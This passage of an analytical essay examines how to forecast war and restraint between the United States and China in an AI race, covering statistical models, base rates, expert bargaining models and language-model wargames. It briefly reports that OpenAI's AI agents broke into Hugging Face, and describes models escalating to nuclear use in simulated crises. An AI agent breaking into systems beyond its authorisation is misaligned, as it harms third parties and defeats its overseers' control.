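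Knowing a state's benefits does not reveal what its elites want, because a government can have little and be content with it. Kenkel and Carroll's replication record also covers 18 other studies that use power as a control variable. Replacing the ratio with the new score usually improved these models' predictions, including out of sample. But *Power, Parity, and Place* (2025) still finds no consensus on whether parity or preponderance is more likely to trigger disputes, and suggests that scholars have neglected how a state's power weakens with distance.

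### Significant variables that forecast little

Ward, Greenhill and Bakke (2010) argued in *The perils of policy by p-value* that conflict researchers had found many statistically significant relationships but paid too little attention to whether these helped predict war.

In large samples, an effect can often be statistically significant yet do little to improve forecasts, as with the effect of the power ratio on who starts a confrontation. Suppose civil war breaks out in 2% of years in mountainous countries and in 1% of years elsewhere. With 5,000 yearly observations of each kind, chance would produce a difference that large less than once in 10,000 tries, so the difference would be statistically significant. But someone forecasting next year for a mountainous country should still predict peace, and would be right 98% of the time.

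*The perils of policy by p-value*, by Ward and his colleagues, reanalysed two prominent models of civil war. One of them, by James Fearon and David Laitin, covered more than a hundred outbreaks but did not put the risk above 50% in any of the years when they occurred. The paper warns that people nonetheless base policy advice on the statistical significance of the variables in such models, and generally ignore how well the models predict. Wars between states are rarer than civil wars, so there is little reason to expect models to predict them better.

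Leaders who served in the military but never saw combat start more confrontations on average, but a forecaster can't tell from this how much including a leader's military record would improve a prediction.

Averages are a problem when the forecast concerns one pair of states. Ward (2016), in *Can We Predict Politics?*, quotes the philosopher Jon Elster's point that predicting a fall in sales after a price rise requires no hypothesis about human behaviour. People can afford less, so on average they buy less, whatever their motives. This reasoning predicts what many shoppers will do on average but is little help in predicting what one shopper will do. The same limit applies if someone argues from capabilities that weak states will fight less because they have the means to fight fewer wars. Radean and Beger (2025), in *Not so average after all*, advise researchers to calculate a variable's effect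 for each case in the data, particularly when the cases carry special meaning, because the average may describe few of them well.

Machine learning has not removed these difficulties. In *(Ir)Reproducible Machine Learning*, the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan checked recent papers on predicting civil war. Of 15 papers that tested their models on held-out data, 12 shared their complete code and data. In 4 of those 12, information from the test cases had leaked into the training data, which makes a model look more accurate than it is. Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected these errors, the complex models did no better than the simple regressions that political scientists had used for decades.

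Publishing forecasts in advance makes it harder to overstate their accuracy. VIEWS, an early-warning system run by researchers in Uppsala and Oslo, publishes monthly forecasts of deaths in armed conflict up to three years ahead. Recent violence is usually the best guide to violence in the near future, so such systems are much better at predicting that a war will continue than that a new one will begin. The United States and China have not fought each other since 1953, so forecasting a war between them means predicting a new one, which is the harder task.

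*Promise of machine learning in violent conflict forecasting* raises the possibility that conflict is too complex to predict, and notes that the Arab Spring began when a Tunisian vegetable seller set himself on fire. Neither an index of capabilities nor a profile of Tunisia's president would have helped anyone predict that act.

### Modelling the people who decide

In the early 1980s, the American political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita began forecasting political decisions from experts' scores of each actor's position, influence and interest in the issue. The experts do not have to predict the outcome themselves.

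Suppose a government is deciding how much to slow its AI programme, on a scale from 0 (no slowdown) to 100 (a year-long halt). Each actor's weight is its influence times its interest, divided by 100.

| Actor | Favoured outcome | Influence | Interest | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armed forces | 10 | 70 | 80 | 56 |
| Economics ministry | 20 | 50 | 60 | 30 |
| President | 60 | 100 | 40 | 40 |
| Foreign ministry | 70 | 40 | 50 | 20 |
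| Science ministry | 80 | 30 | 90 | 27 |

If the position with half the weight on either side wins, as in a vote, the forecast is 60, the president's position. Bueno de Mesquita's model also simulates bargaining. Each actor decides whether to challenge the others by estimating its chance of success from everyone's weights and the stakes from the distance between positions. Weaker actors make concessions, and the calculation repeats until no actor expects to gain from another challenge.

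The example also shows how sensitive such a forecast can be to the experts' estimates. If they had put the armed forces' interest at 85 instead of 80, the armed forces' weight would be 59.5 and the forecast would drop from 60 to 20. A weighted average of the positions would be about 41 either way. Most real decisions are presumably further from a tie than this example, but nobody can measure a general's interest in an issue to within five points.

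Bueno de Mesquita published some of his forecasts before the events. In 1984 he predicted that Ali Khamenei and Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani would lead Iran after Ayatollah Khomeini, and five years later they did. The better-known evidence comes from the CIA, which used a version of his model in the 1980s. Stanley Feder, a CIA analyst, reported that its forecasts were right about 90% of the time. The questions included how fully France would take part in the American missile defence programme and what policy Beijing would adopt towards Taiwan's role in the Asian Development Bank.

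This 90% score is the strongest record that anyone has claimed for modelling elites, but there are several reasons to discount it. Feder reported that conventional analysis was usually right too, although the model predicted the exact outcome about twice as often. Outsiders can't check the full list of cases, so they don't know whether analysts chose questions that suited the method, with familiar actors and positions that fit on one scale. The score also means little without a comparison. If governments leave their policy roughly unchanged in 85% of such decisions, someone who always predicted no change would do nearly as well.

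A forecast can also be so vague that several different outcomes would make it right. "Limited French participation", for example, might describe anything from one research contract to fifty.

The experts may deserve most of the credit for these forecasts. In *The European Union Decides* (2006), Robert Thomson and a team of European political scientists tested a range of models against European Union decisions, using expert ratings of the same three kinds. They found that a simple weighted average of the positions did about as well as the elaborate bargaining models, or better. The bargaining models therefore seem to add little once a forecaster knows what each party wants and how much weight it carries.

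That weakens the case for Bueno de Mesquita's model but strengthens the case for finding out about preferences, which were the useful input. It also suggests that forecasters should ask experts to describe the people in a government, which they may do much better than predicting what will happen. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from political experts over two decades and found that simple extrapolations of past trends were more accurate.

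European governments, however, state their positions openly and negotiate for months. An expert on China's leaders has to infer most of the ratings, which brings back the risk of circular reasoning. Decisions to attack are also far rarer than decisions about a development bank.

### False alarms when war is rare

False alarms are an even bigger problem in forecasting war than in detecting bids for AI dominance, if war is the rarer event. Suppose two rivals have a 1% chance of going to war in any given year, and a warning sign appears in 80% of the years in which war breaks out and 20% of the years in which it doesn't. In 1,000 such years, the sign would appear in 8 of the 10 years with an outbreak of war and 198 of the 990 peaceful years. Only 8 of the 206 warnings would be correct, so an analyst who saw the sign would have reason to raise the estimated risk of war from 1% to about 4%.

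A neural network trained on pairs of states correctly classified 82% of militarised disputes in the Cold War and 72% of the cases without one. For earlier decades, the success rate was close to 65% for both. If 3% of pairs had a dispute in a given year, then even at the Cold War success rates, about 11 out of 12 predicted disputes would not have happened.

The same arithmetic makes restraint look easier to predict than it is. Someone who forecast peace every year for these two rivals would be right 99% of the time without knowing anything about their capabilities or their leaders. A theory of when states refrain from attacking should therefore be judged by whether it beats this forecast, which requires identifying the rare years when restraint fails.

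Arms races are a warning sign of war. They also connect restraint in development with restraint in using force, since states that race have already given up the first. In one of the political scientist Susan Sample's analyses from 1997, 14 of 53 disputes involving major states escalated to war when an arms race was under way (26%), compared with 17 of 204 when there was none (8%). The rate was roughly three times as high during an arms race, yet almost three-quarters of those disputes still ended without war. Earlier scholars who defined arms races differently had reached conclusions ranging from arms races almost always leading to war to no clear link at all.

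How alarming a sign is depends heavily on the starting risk. Rao (2026), in *Revenge of the Experts*, argues that most academic models start from the wrong place, because they cover every pair of countries in the world, including pairs such as Indonesia and Bolivia that have nothing to fight about. Analysts usually want to know what happens once a crisis has begun. Rao takes the figures from the International Crisis Behavior project, which records cases where leaders perceived a serious threat, had limited time to respond and saw a real possibility of fighting. Since 1945, 17% of these crises have reached full-scale war. The 80% warning sign then means something quite different:

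| Starting risk of war | Risk if the sign appears | Risk if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (the two rivals in an ordinary year) | 3.9% | 0.25% |
| 17% (a crisis since 1945) | 45% | 4.9% |

The way a crisis begins also helps predict whether it will escalate. Crises that opened with violence led to serious clashes or full-scale war 61% of the time, compared with 19% for those that opened with mobilisations or other non-violent military moves and 23% for those that opened with verbal, political or economic acts. Non-violent troop movements were therefore no stronger a warning of escalation than words or sanctions.

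Rao advises analysts to rely on the record of what each side did rather than guess at private beliefs. But one of the best predictors in the same data is whether leaders believed the threat was existential. When they did, 69% of crises led to serious clashes or war, compared with 37% when they saw less at stake. The difference may be somewhat exaggerated, because researchers coded leaders' perceptions knowing how each crisis had ended. If the difference holds up, leaders' beliefs about the stakes help forecast restraint when a forecast matters most.

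### Crises played by people and by language models

Real crises are rare, so some researchers simulate them. RAND runs exercises in which participants play advisers to the American government on the day after a breakthrough in artificial general intelligence. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series built around a scenario called Two Moonshots. Participants who believed that the first state to reach the goal would gain a lasting advantage urged more aggressive responses than the others did. Everyone had received the same scenario, so the capability gap can't explain the disagreement.

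A longer-running game, Intelligence Rising, gives teams the roles of governments and AI companies. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that governments in the game that see themselves falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader in the race from deploying radically transformative AI. Preventive war theorists expect this behaviour from a state facing a sudden loss of power. But the players risk nothing and know the game is about an AI race, so the results are better evidence of which options occur to people than of how often a government would choose them.

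Language models make such games much cheaper to run. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three of them (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. One state had better technology and more warheads, and the other had a much larger army. The two sides moved simultaneously. Each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack.

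Payne designed two of the seven scenarios to test power transition theory, and reports strong support for it. The rising side escalated faster, while the declining side argued that backing down would encourage challenges elsewhere. In all of these games, the models' written reasoning included the need to act before the balance of power shifted.

The same games also produced evidence for the leader-centred view. In a scenario about the credibility of alliances, a game between Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against major cities within 16 turns. When GPT-5.2 played itself in that scenario, neither side went beyond announcing that it might consider nuclear weapons, and the game ran for the full 40 turns. GPT-5.2 lost all four games against other models without a deadline and won six out of eight with one. Payne concludes that who the actor was and how time was framed mattered more than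 material capabilities, which he considers a challenge to structural realism.

### Testing a theory on models trained on it

Payne's evidence for power transition theory is weaker than it looks, because the players' instructions contained the theory. The rising state was told that this was its moment to challenge the established order, and the declining state was told that appearing weak would accelerate its decline. In one game, Claude justified its opening move by noting that the scenario "explicitly states this opportunity may not come again". Claude was acting on what it had been told, so moves like this can't support a theory about why leaders see a closing window of opportunity.

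Even without such instructions, the theory would have reached the models through their training text, which includes decades of writing on strategy. A model might produce an argument about declining hegemons because scholars often write such arguments, whether or not governments reason that way. Payne acknowledges the risk that the Cold War framing primed the models, but replies that they behaved very differently from one another under identical framing, and that the differences persisted when they swapped sides. This is good evidence that the framing didn't dictate every move, but it doesn't rule out the framing or the training text as the source of the models' shared reasoning about rising and declining powers.

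The scoring also penalized a side for being more restrained than its opponent. After each turn, the side that escalated more gained territory in proportion to the difference between the two actions, and a large enough lead ended the game. This may help explain why no model chose any of the eight options for concession or withdrawal in 21 games, a result that Payne finds puzzling and somewhat alarming.

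At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the models' games, while no government has used a nuclear weapon since 1945. Payne suggests that the models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev, or that 80 years without nuclear use may have been partly luck. Either way, simulations that differ this much from the historical record can't yet give forecasters a base rate for restraint. Payne also cites an earlier comparison, set in a crisis between the United States and China, in which language models were more aggressive than national security experts and didn't respond to differences in their opponents' characteristics. That unresponsiveness would make them unsuitable for studying whether leaders' preferences matter.

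A fairer test would remove the theory from the instructions. Researchers could give the models only force levels, growth rates and past actions, vary whether one state was about to overtake the other, and see whether the models behaved differently when it was. Payne's 21 games are too few for this, as he accepts, and fewer than nine of them used the power transition scenarios. Even a clear result would show only how the models behave, not how governments do. Historical cases can't show whether the models predict what governments do, because a model asked about July 1914 has already been trained on accounts of what happened in August. Its predictions count as out-of-sample only if researchers record them before the event, and they then have to be more accurate than a forecast that nothing will happen.

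## What each view predicts for the United States and China in 2026

Nobody knows yet what the United States and China will do, so a language model can forecast their behavior without already knowing the outcome, as it does for July 1914. A forecast based on any of the four views requires an estimate of the gap in AI capabilities and, to different degrees, some knowledge of what the two governments want and believe.

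### The gap at the end of 2026

The clearest American lead is in computing power. In 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in its data set of AI supercomputers and China about 15%. That gave China a fifth of the American total, far below the 80% threshold for parity. The data set covered perhaps 10% to 20% of the world's AI computing power, and both countries have added a great deal of computing power since, so these figures are only a rough guide to the current ratio.

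Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary and lead American official on China, said on 20 November 2026 that the best AI chip China could buy under licence was the H200, which Nvidia ranks below its newest products. He thought China was probably many years behind in making its own, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Bessent has a political reason to claim that American export controls are working. On 16 November the Commerce Department also restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies can rent computing power. A count of only the chips inside China would have underestimated the computing power those companies could use.

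The gap between the two countries' best models looks much smaller. Chinese companies make many of the leading open models, which anyone can download and run, so analysts often use open models to estimate how far behind China is. Edwards and Emberson of Epoch AI found in May 2026 that open models were about four months behind the best models overall. In July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, put the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months.

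Neither figure measures the gap between the two states, because American companies also publish open models and Chinese companies keep some of theirs closed. Both figures also omit unreleased models that laboratories use internally or share with their governments. The institute's estimate covers a single skill, which matters a lot for sabotage but much less for economic growth.

Applying the 80% rule also requires converting a lag in months into a ratio, and that ratio depends on how fast AI is improving. If capabilities double every year, a developer four months behind has 79% of the leader's capabilities, which is almost parity. If they double every four months, the same developer has only 50%.

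China's position may depend partly on American models. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). If copying is much of the reason China's lag is small, Chinese developers could stay close behind for years without being able to overtake American companies, and a forecaster who extended the trend would wrongly predict that they would.

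The two countries' military use of AI is much harder to compare, because neither publishes figures that would show which one uses it better. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that the Chinese military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security in Washington, finds that both countries see AI as potentially decisive for future military advantage, but also that less advanced countries can easily adapt AI tools for the battlefield. If so, having models a few months ahead of a rival's may give a country little advantage in a war.

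The best-known Chinese figures on the economic use of AI are targets. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, set a goal of more than 70% penetration for AI devices and software agents by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. Company surveys in the two countries use different questions, so their results are hard to compare. CNAS judges that China has a considerable advantage in one area, the use of AI for surveillance and state control, where Chinese suppliers have a large captive market at home and a growing one abroad.

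A power transition theorist could therefore conclude that China is far behind if they measure computing power, nearly level if they compare models and progress is slow enough, or already ahead if they use the Composite Index, which leaves AI out.

### What Chinese leaders want

Xi Jinping publicly favours both faster AI development and firmer control. Under a 2017 plan, China is to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi told Communist Party leaders to make China self-reliant in AI and to build systems for risk warning and emergency response. When he met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, he said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

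Xi gave up little by stating these preferences, so spending and regulation are better evidence of what he would sacrifice. In 2024 the Chinese government and state banks put 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion, into a fund for the chip industry. China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require many companies to pass a security assessment before they offer a service to the public. But the rules exempt research and development that the public can't use. A Chinese laboratory could train a far more powerful model without triggering them, so they are evidence of restraint in releasing AI but not in developing it.

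Specialists disagree about whether Beijing is trying to reach superintelligence first or mainly wants to spread AI through the economy. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, took the race seriously enough to recommend a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. People who doubt that China is racing can point to its official plans, which concentrate on factories, hospitals and public services. Those who think it is racing can reply that DeepSeek's founder has named AGI as his company's goal and Alibaba's chief executive has named superintelligence. But a company's ambitions aren't the state's, and a government that wanted superintelligence would have good reason not to announce it.

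The shortage of chips makes this dispute hard to settle. A state with too few chips for the largest training runs would probably emphasise adoption whatever its leaders wanted, because it could still pursue adoption with the chips it had.

Bessent says that Chinese customers have ordered few H200s because China is trying to develop its own chips. A government that expected AI to bring a decisive strategic advantage within a year or two should want every good chip it could get, even if buying them hurt its own chip industry. The small orders therefore suggest that Beijing expects a long competition.

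I wouldn't put much weight on this, because there are other explanations. Chinese companies could have been renting better chips abroad. Supply has also stopped. Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump’s chip remarks* reports that Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on 17 November that the company was no longer shipping licensed products from the H200 family to China. Low sales after that date therefore aren't evidence of what Beijing wants.

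The minerals trade offers better evidence of Chinese restraint. China dominates the supply of several minerals that chipmakers and arms manufacturers need, and it used export controls on them against the United States in the trade war of 2025. The U.S. Commerce Department's new rule on remote access gave it a reason to do so again. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, but Beijing had not reimposed its controls on rare earths when the two presidents met three days later. This is restraint in use, since China has a lead in minerals and was not exploiting it.

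China seems to be waiting partly because of what it believes about who matters in Washington. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero says Trump is Xi's "best option", because officials in Beijing blame the latest controls on divisions within his administration. If they thought Trump himself wanted the controls, they would have less reason to wait, even though the gap in minerals would be the same.

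### What American leaders want

Trump's public position changed within two months. In September he was reluctant to add guardrails to AI because he wanted to preserve American leadership. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and called the technology "almost completely good", though he also said "we have to be careful". Back in Washington on 20 November, he announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", because AI "may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what the guardrails would contain or when they would apply.

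The gap between the two countries can't have changed much in that time, so it doesn't explain the change in tone, but domestic events may. Growing technology outages had led Trump to replace the White House's cyber director, and voters from both parties had shown in the midterm elections that they opposed unlimited growth in data centres. However, a new phrase at a press conference is weak evidence of a new preference. At the same press conference, Trump promised to keep pushing for data centres and threatened to penalise companies that build them abroad.

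His officials have left any slowdown to the companies. In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Bessent blamed OpenAI's management and added that AI laboratories could slow their research whenever they liked, according to *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, a report in Hong Kong's 信報財經新聞. Some of the laboratories' leaders say they want to slow down together. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for coordination across the industry and between countries in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing. Both face the problem in the race game described earlier, where even a player who fears disaster should hold back only if it trusts the others to do so.

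If American companies slowed down on their own, this would not be government restraint in the sense that matters for the theories, because the government would not have made a decision. Chinese leaders might not notice the difference, or might not believe that the companies had acted independently.

Export controls show a strong American preference for staying ahead, but they restrain China's development, not America's. Bessent calls the American lead the best protection against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers use in cyberattacks. CNAS considers even near-equal capabilities hazardous, because it expects an uncooperative China to start a race to the bottom in standards, and it wants the United States to seek "decisive technical superiority". Officials who accept this view will treat a shrinking gap as a threat whatever China intends. Chan feared that power transition theory would encourage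 this kind of self-fulfilling belief.

The administration is also divided. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has favoured selling American chips to China, while Bessent has been more hawkish. Trump says he wants to sell only "older chips" and would accept selling none, but points out that China would then make its own. Bessent played down these differences and said everyone was committed to following the president's instructions.

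The rule on remote access shows why a forecaster would need to know who has influence as well as who holds which view. The Commerce Department issued the rule, but according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it. An analyst who predicted chip policy from Commerce Secretary Lutnick's views would have expected something milder. Lutnick was under pressure at the time, partly because Nvidia's chief executive, who shared his view on chip sales, had just resigned in a scandal. Neither the capability gap nor Trump's record would have helped anyone foresee that.

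### The AI dialogue

Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, led the first round of AI talks in the United States in September 2026, just before Xi's state visit to Washington. They agreed to set up a formal dialogue and a hotline for AI emergencies. Bessent wanted the two sides to work towards a shared view of the main dangers, such as AI agents that escape control and non-state groups that use AI for cyberattacks.

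The two governments then published nearly identical texts, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. Both governments promised an exchange of views on risks and benefits, and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House used the term "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and promised the next exchange "by November 2026". China's State Council used "AI" and promised the exchange "in November 2026". Neither text commits anyone to slow down, limit or inspect anything.

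The two governments describe the dialogue's purpose differently. Asked whether it would be enough to govern AI worldwide, the Chinese foreign ministry said the United Nations should remain the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Bessent described a narrower, bilateral task on 10 November. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and warned against "illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

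Their accounts of the Shenzhen meeting differ more. Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same interview he spoke of "major military actions", a much smaller category. A drone that picks its own target would break the broad version but probably not the narrow one. In Xinhua's account, Xi called for human control of AI in general, and there is no mention of a military agreement. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included one. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by 28 November neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

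Even a clear agreement of this kind would reveal little about preferences. Presumably neither army wanted software to start a major operation by itself, so neither gives up anything by promising not to allow it. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden made a similar but more precise statement that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Liao worries about less dramatic cases, where he thinks commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends unless the two sides define which decisions must stay with people.

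The two governments set the formal exchange they had promised, which was separate from the leaders' meeting, for 27 November and prepared it through their existing trade talks, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report by the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. Whether it went ahead as planned, and with what result, is unconfirmed. A meeting alone would be weak evidence of restraint. An incident channel that officials used, or a joint test of a model before release, would be stronger evidence, because each would reveal something a government might prefer to hide.

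The two militaries also held talks on crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November and on safety at sea in Shanghai later that month, as Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports. Such meetings can prevent a collision from becoming a crisis. They don't make either side less able to attack, so they matter most if the danger comes from accidents and misreadings.

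### What the four views predict

Power transition theory and the preventive war account are theories of war, so their entries under "development" and "use" in this table extend them in ways that some of their supporters might dispute.

| View | Restraint from attack | Restraint in development | Restraint in use | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power transition | Likely while China is clearly behind; less likely if a dissatisfied China catches up | Little, because the challenger wants to rise and the dominant state wants to stay ahead | The United States uses a lead to defend the existing order; a dissatisfied China would use one to change it | China overtakes the United States, remains dissatisfied by measures fixed in advance, and the risk of war does not rise |
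| Preventive war | Likely while change looks gradual; unlikely if one side expects a sudden, lasting loss and a cheap attack would stop it | Possible if a rising state fears attack and its rival can see the restraint | Unreliable, since the leader can't bind itself | A government expects such a loss, has a cheap way to prevent it, and does nothing |
| Deterrence and race models | Very likely for open war, because of nuclear retaliation; less so for covert sabotage | Little in a close race, unless both sides fear disaster and trust each other | Likely while the rival can still retaliate | One side openly attacks the other's homeland despite secure retaliation, or both slow down in a close race without that fear or trust |
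| Leader-centred | Likely under Trump and Xi, who both want stable relations; could change with either man | Little under current leaders, but a change of mind could alter this quickly | Depends almost entirely on who holds the lead | Leaders with very different views take office and policy stays the same |

Over the next year or so, all four views expect the United States and China not to fight a deliberate war and expect neither government to slow AI development much. These are the two outcomes that are easiest to observe. If both predictions hold in 2027, supporters of every view will be able to claim success, but no view will have predicted better than the simple forecast that nothing changes.

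Under every view, a decisive strategic advantage would also make current evidence much less useful. In power transition theory, it would end parity at once. Preventive war theorists would expect the danger to peak just before one side gained the advantage. Deterrence would fail if the advantage removed the other side's ability to retaliate. Leader-centred predictions would then depend on a few people, and nobody has seen how they behave with that much power.

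The views disagree about what would happen if the new export controls worked and doubled the American lead over the next year. Power transition theorists should expect less danger from the wider gap but more from China's anger at the controls, which Chinese officials already call "economic coercion". Preventive war theorists should expect more danger if Beijing thinks its relative decline will be large and permanent. Armstrong and colleagues' race model implies that American developers could be more careful, while Stafford and colleagues' implies that a hostile China might take less care in order to catch up, provided it was not too far behind. In the leader-centred view, the result depends on whether Xi expects the controls to remain after the officials who wrote them leave office.

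So far Beijing has threatened to retaliate but has mostly waited. This is only slight evidence against the most alarming version of the preventive war account, because the rule was a few days old and Chinese leaders may not expect it to work.

A change of president would be a cleaner test of the leader-centred view. Trump expressed that view in its simplest form when he told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". He has about two years left in office. If a successor with different views took over and the capability gap stayed about the same, structuralists would expect American policy to continue and leader-centred theorists would expect it to change. The midterm elections in November, in which the Republicans lost ground, were a weaker test. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University argues in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts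 to steer China-US relations* (2026) that the result did not alter Trump's basic approach to China, but both camps would have predicted that because the president had not changed.

One case can't settle much. Even in the data most favourable to power transition theory, about half of the overtakings happened without war, so a peaceful overtaking by China would hardly refute it. The leader-centred view would be even harder to refute, because its supporters can always say they misread the leaders. They could prevent this by recording their estimates of Xi's and Trump's beliefs now.

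### The same gap with different beliefs

The beliefs that Burdette and Demelash stress could change a forecast for China even if the capability gap stays the same, and a simple calculation shows by how much.

Suppose the United States is ahead and China could sabotage its leading AI programme, halving the chance that the United States gains a decisive strategic advantage. China would lose 100 if the United States gained that advantage and exploited it, and 200 if the sabotage led to war. China's expected gain from sabotage is then half the original chance of an American advantage, times the chance that the United States would exploit it, times 100. Its expected loss is the chance of war times 200.

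| Chance of a decisive American advantage | Chance that the United States would exploit it | Chance that sabotage leads to war | Gain from sabotage | Cost of sabotage | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 10% | 2.5 | 20 | Restraint |
| 80% | 30% | 10% | 12 | 20 | Restraint |
| 80% | 75% | 10% | 30 | 20 | Sabotage |
| 80% | 75% | 20% | 30 | 40 | Restraint |

The percentages are Chinese leaders' estimates, which may be wrong. Each country has the same chips, models and missiles in every row. Leaders who think a decisive American advantage is unlikely hold back because they see little to prevent. Those who think it is likely may still hold back, either because they trust the United States not to exploit it or because they expect sabotage to start a war. American signals of restraint might persuade Beijing to lower its 75% estimate in the third row, but would make no difference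 in the first.

These beliefs also affect development. If Xi thinks a decisive advantage is unlikely, he can spread China's limited chips across industry and wait for better Chinese ones. If he thinks one is close, he has a strong reason to put them all into one AI programme, even if factories and hospitals go without. American leaders who expect AI to remain an ordinary, if important, technology can sell China older chips for the revenue. Those who expect it to decide the balance of power should sell none, and might consider sabotage if China were about to catch up.

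Neither government is yet behaving as if it expected a decisive advantage within a year or two. China bought few H200s when it could, and has kept some of its strongest economic weapons in reserve. The United States still allows licensed sales of those chips to China, although Nvidia has stopped shipping them. The November rule brings American policy closer to what a believer in decisive advantage would want, but an ordinary trade hawk would support it too, so it doesn't show that American beliefs have changed.

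Chinese leaders' beliefs could change much faster than the capability gap. If they already thought there was a 75% chance that the United States would exploit a decisive advantage, and a 10% chance that sabotage would lead to war, sabotage would look worthwhile once they were only about 53% confident that the United States would gain that advantage. An intelligence report about an unreleased American model might make them that confident.
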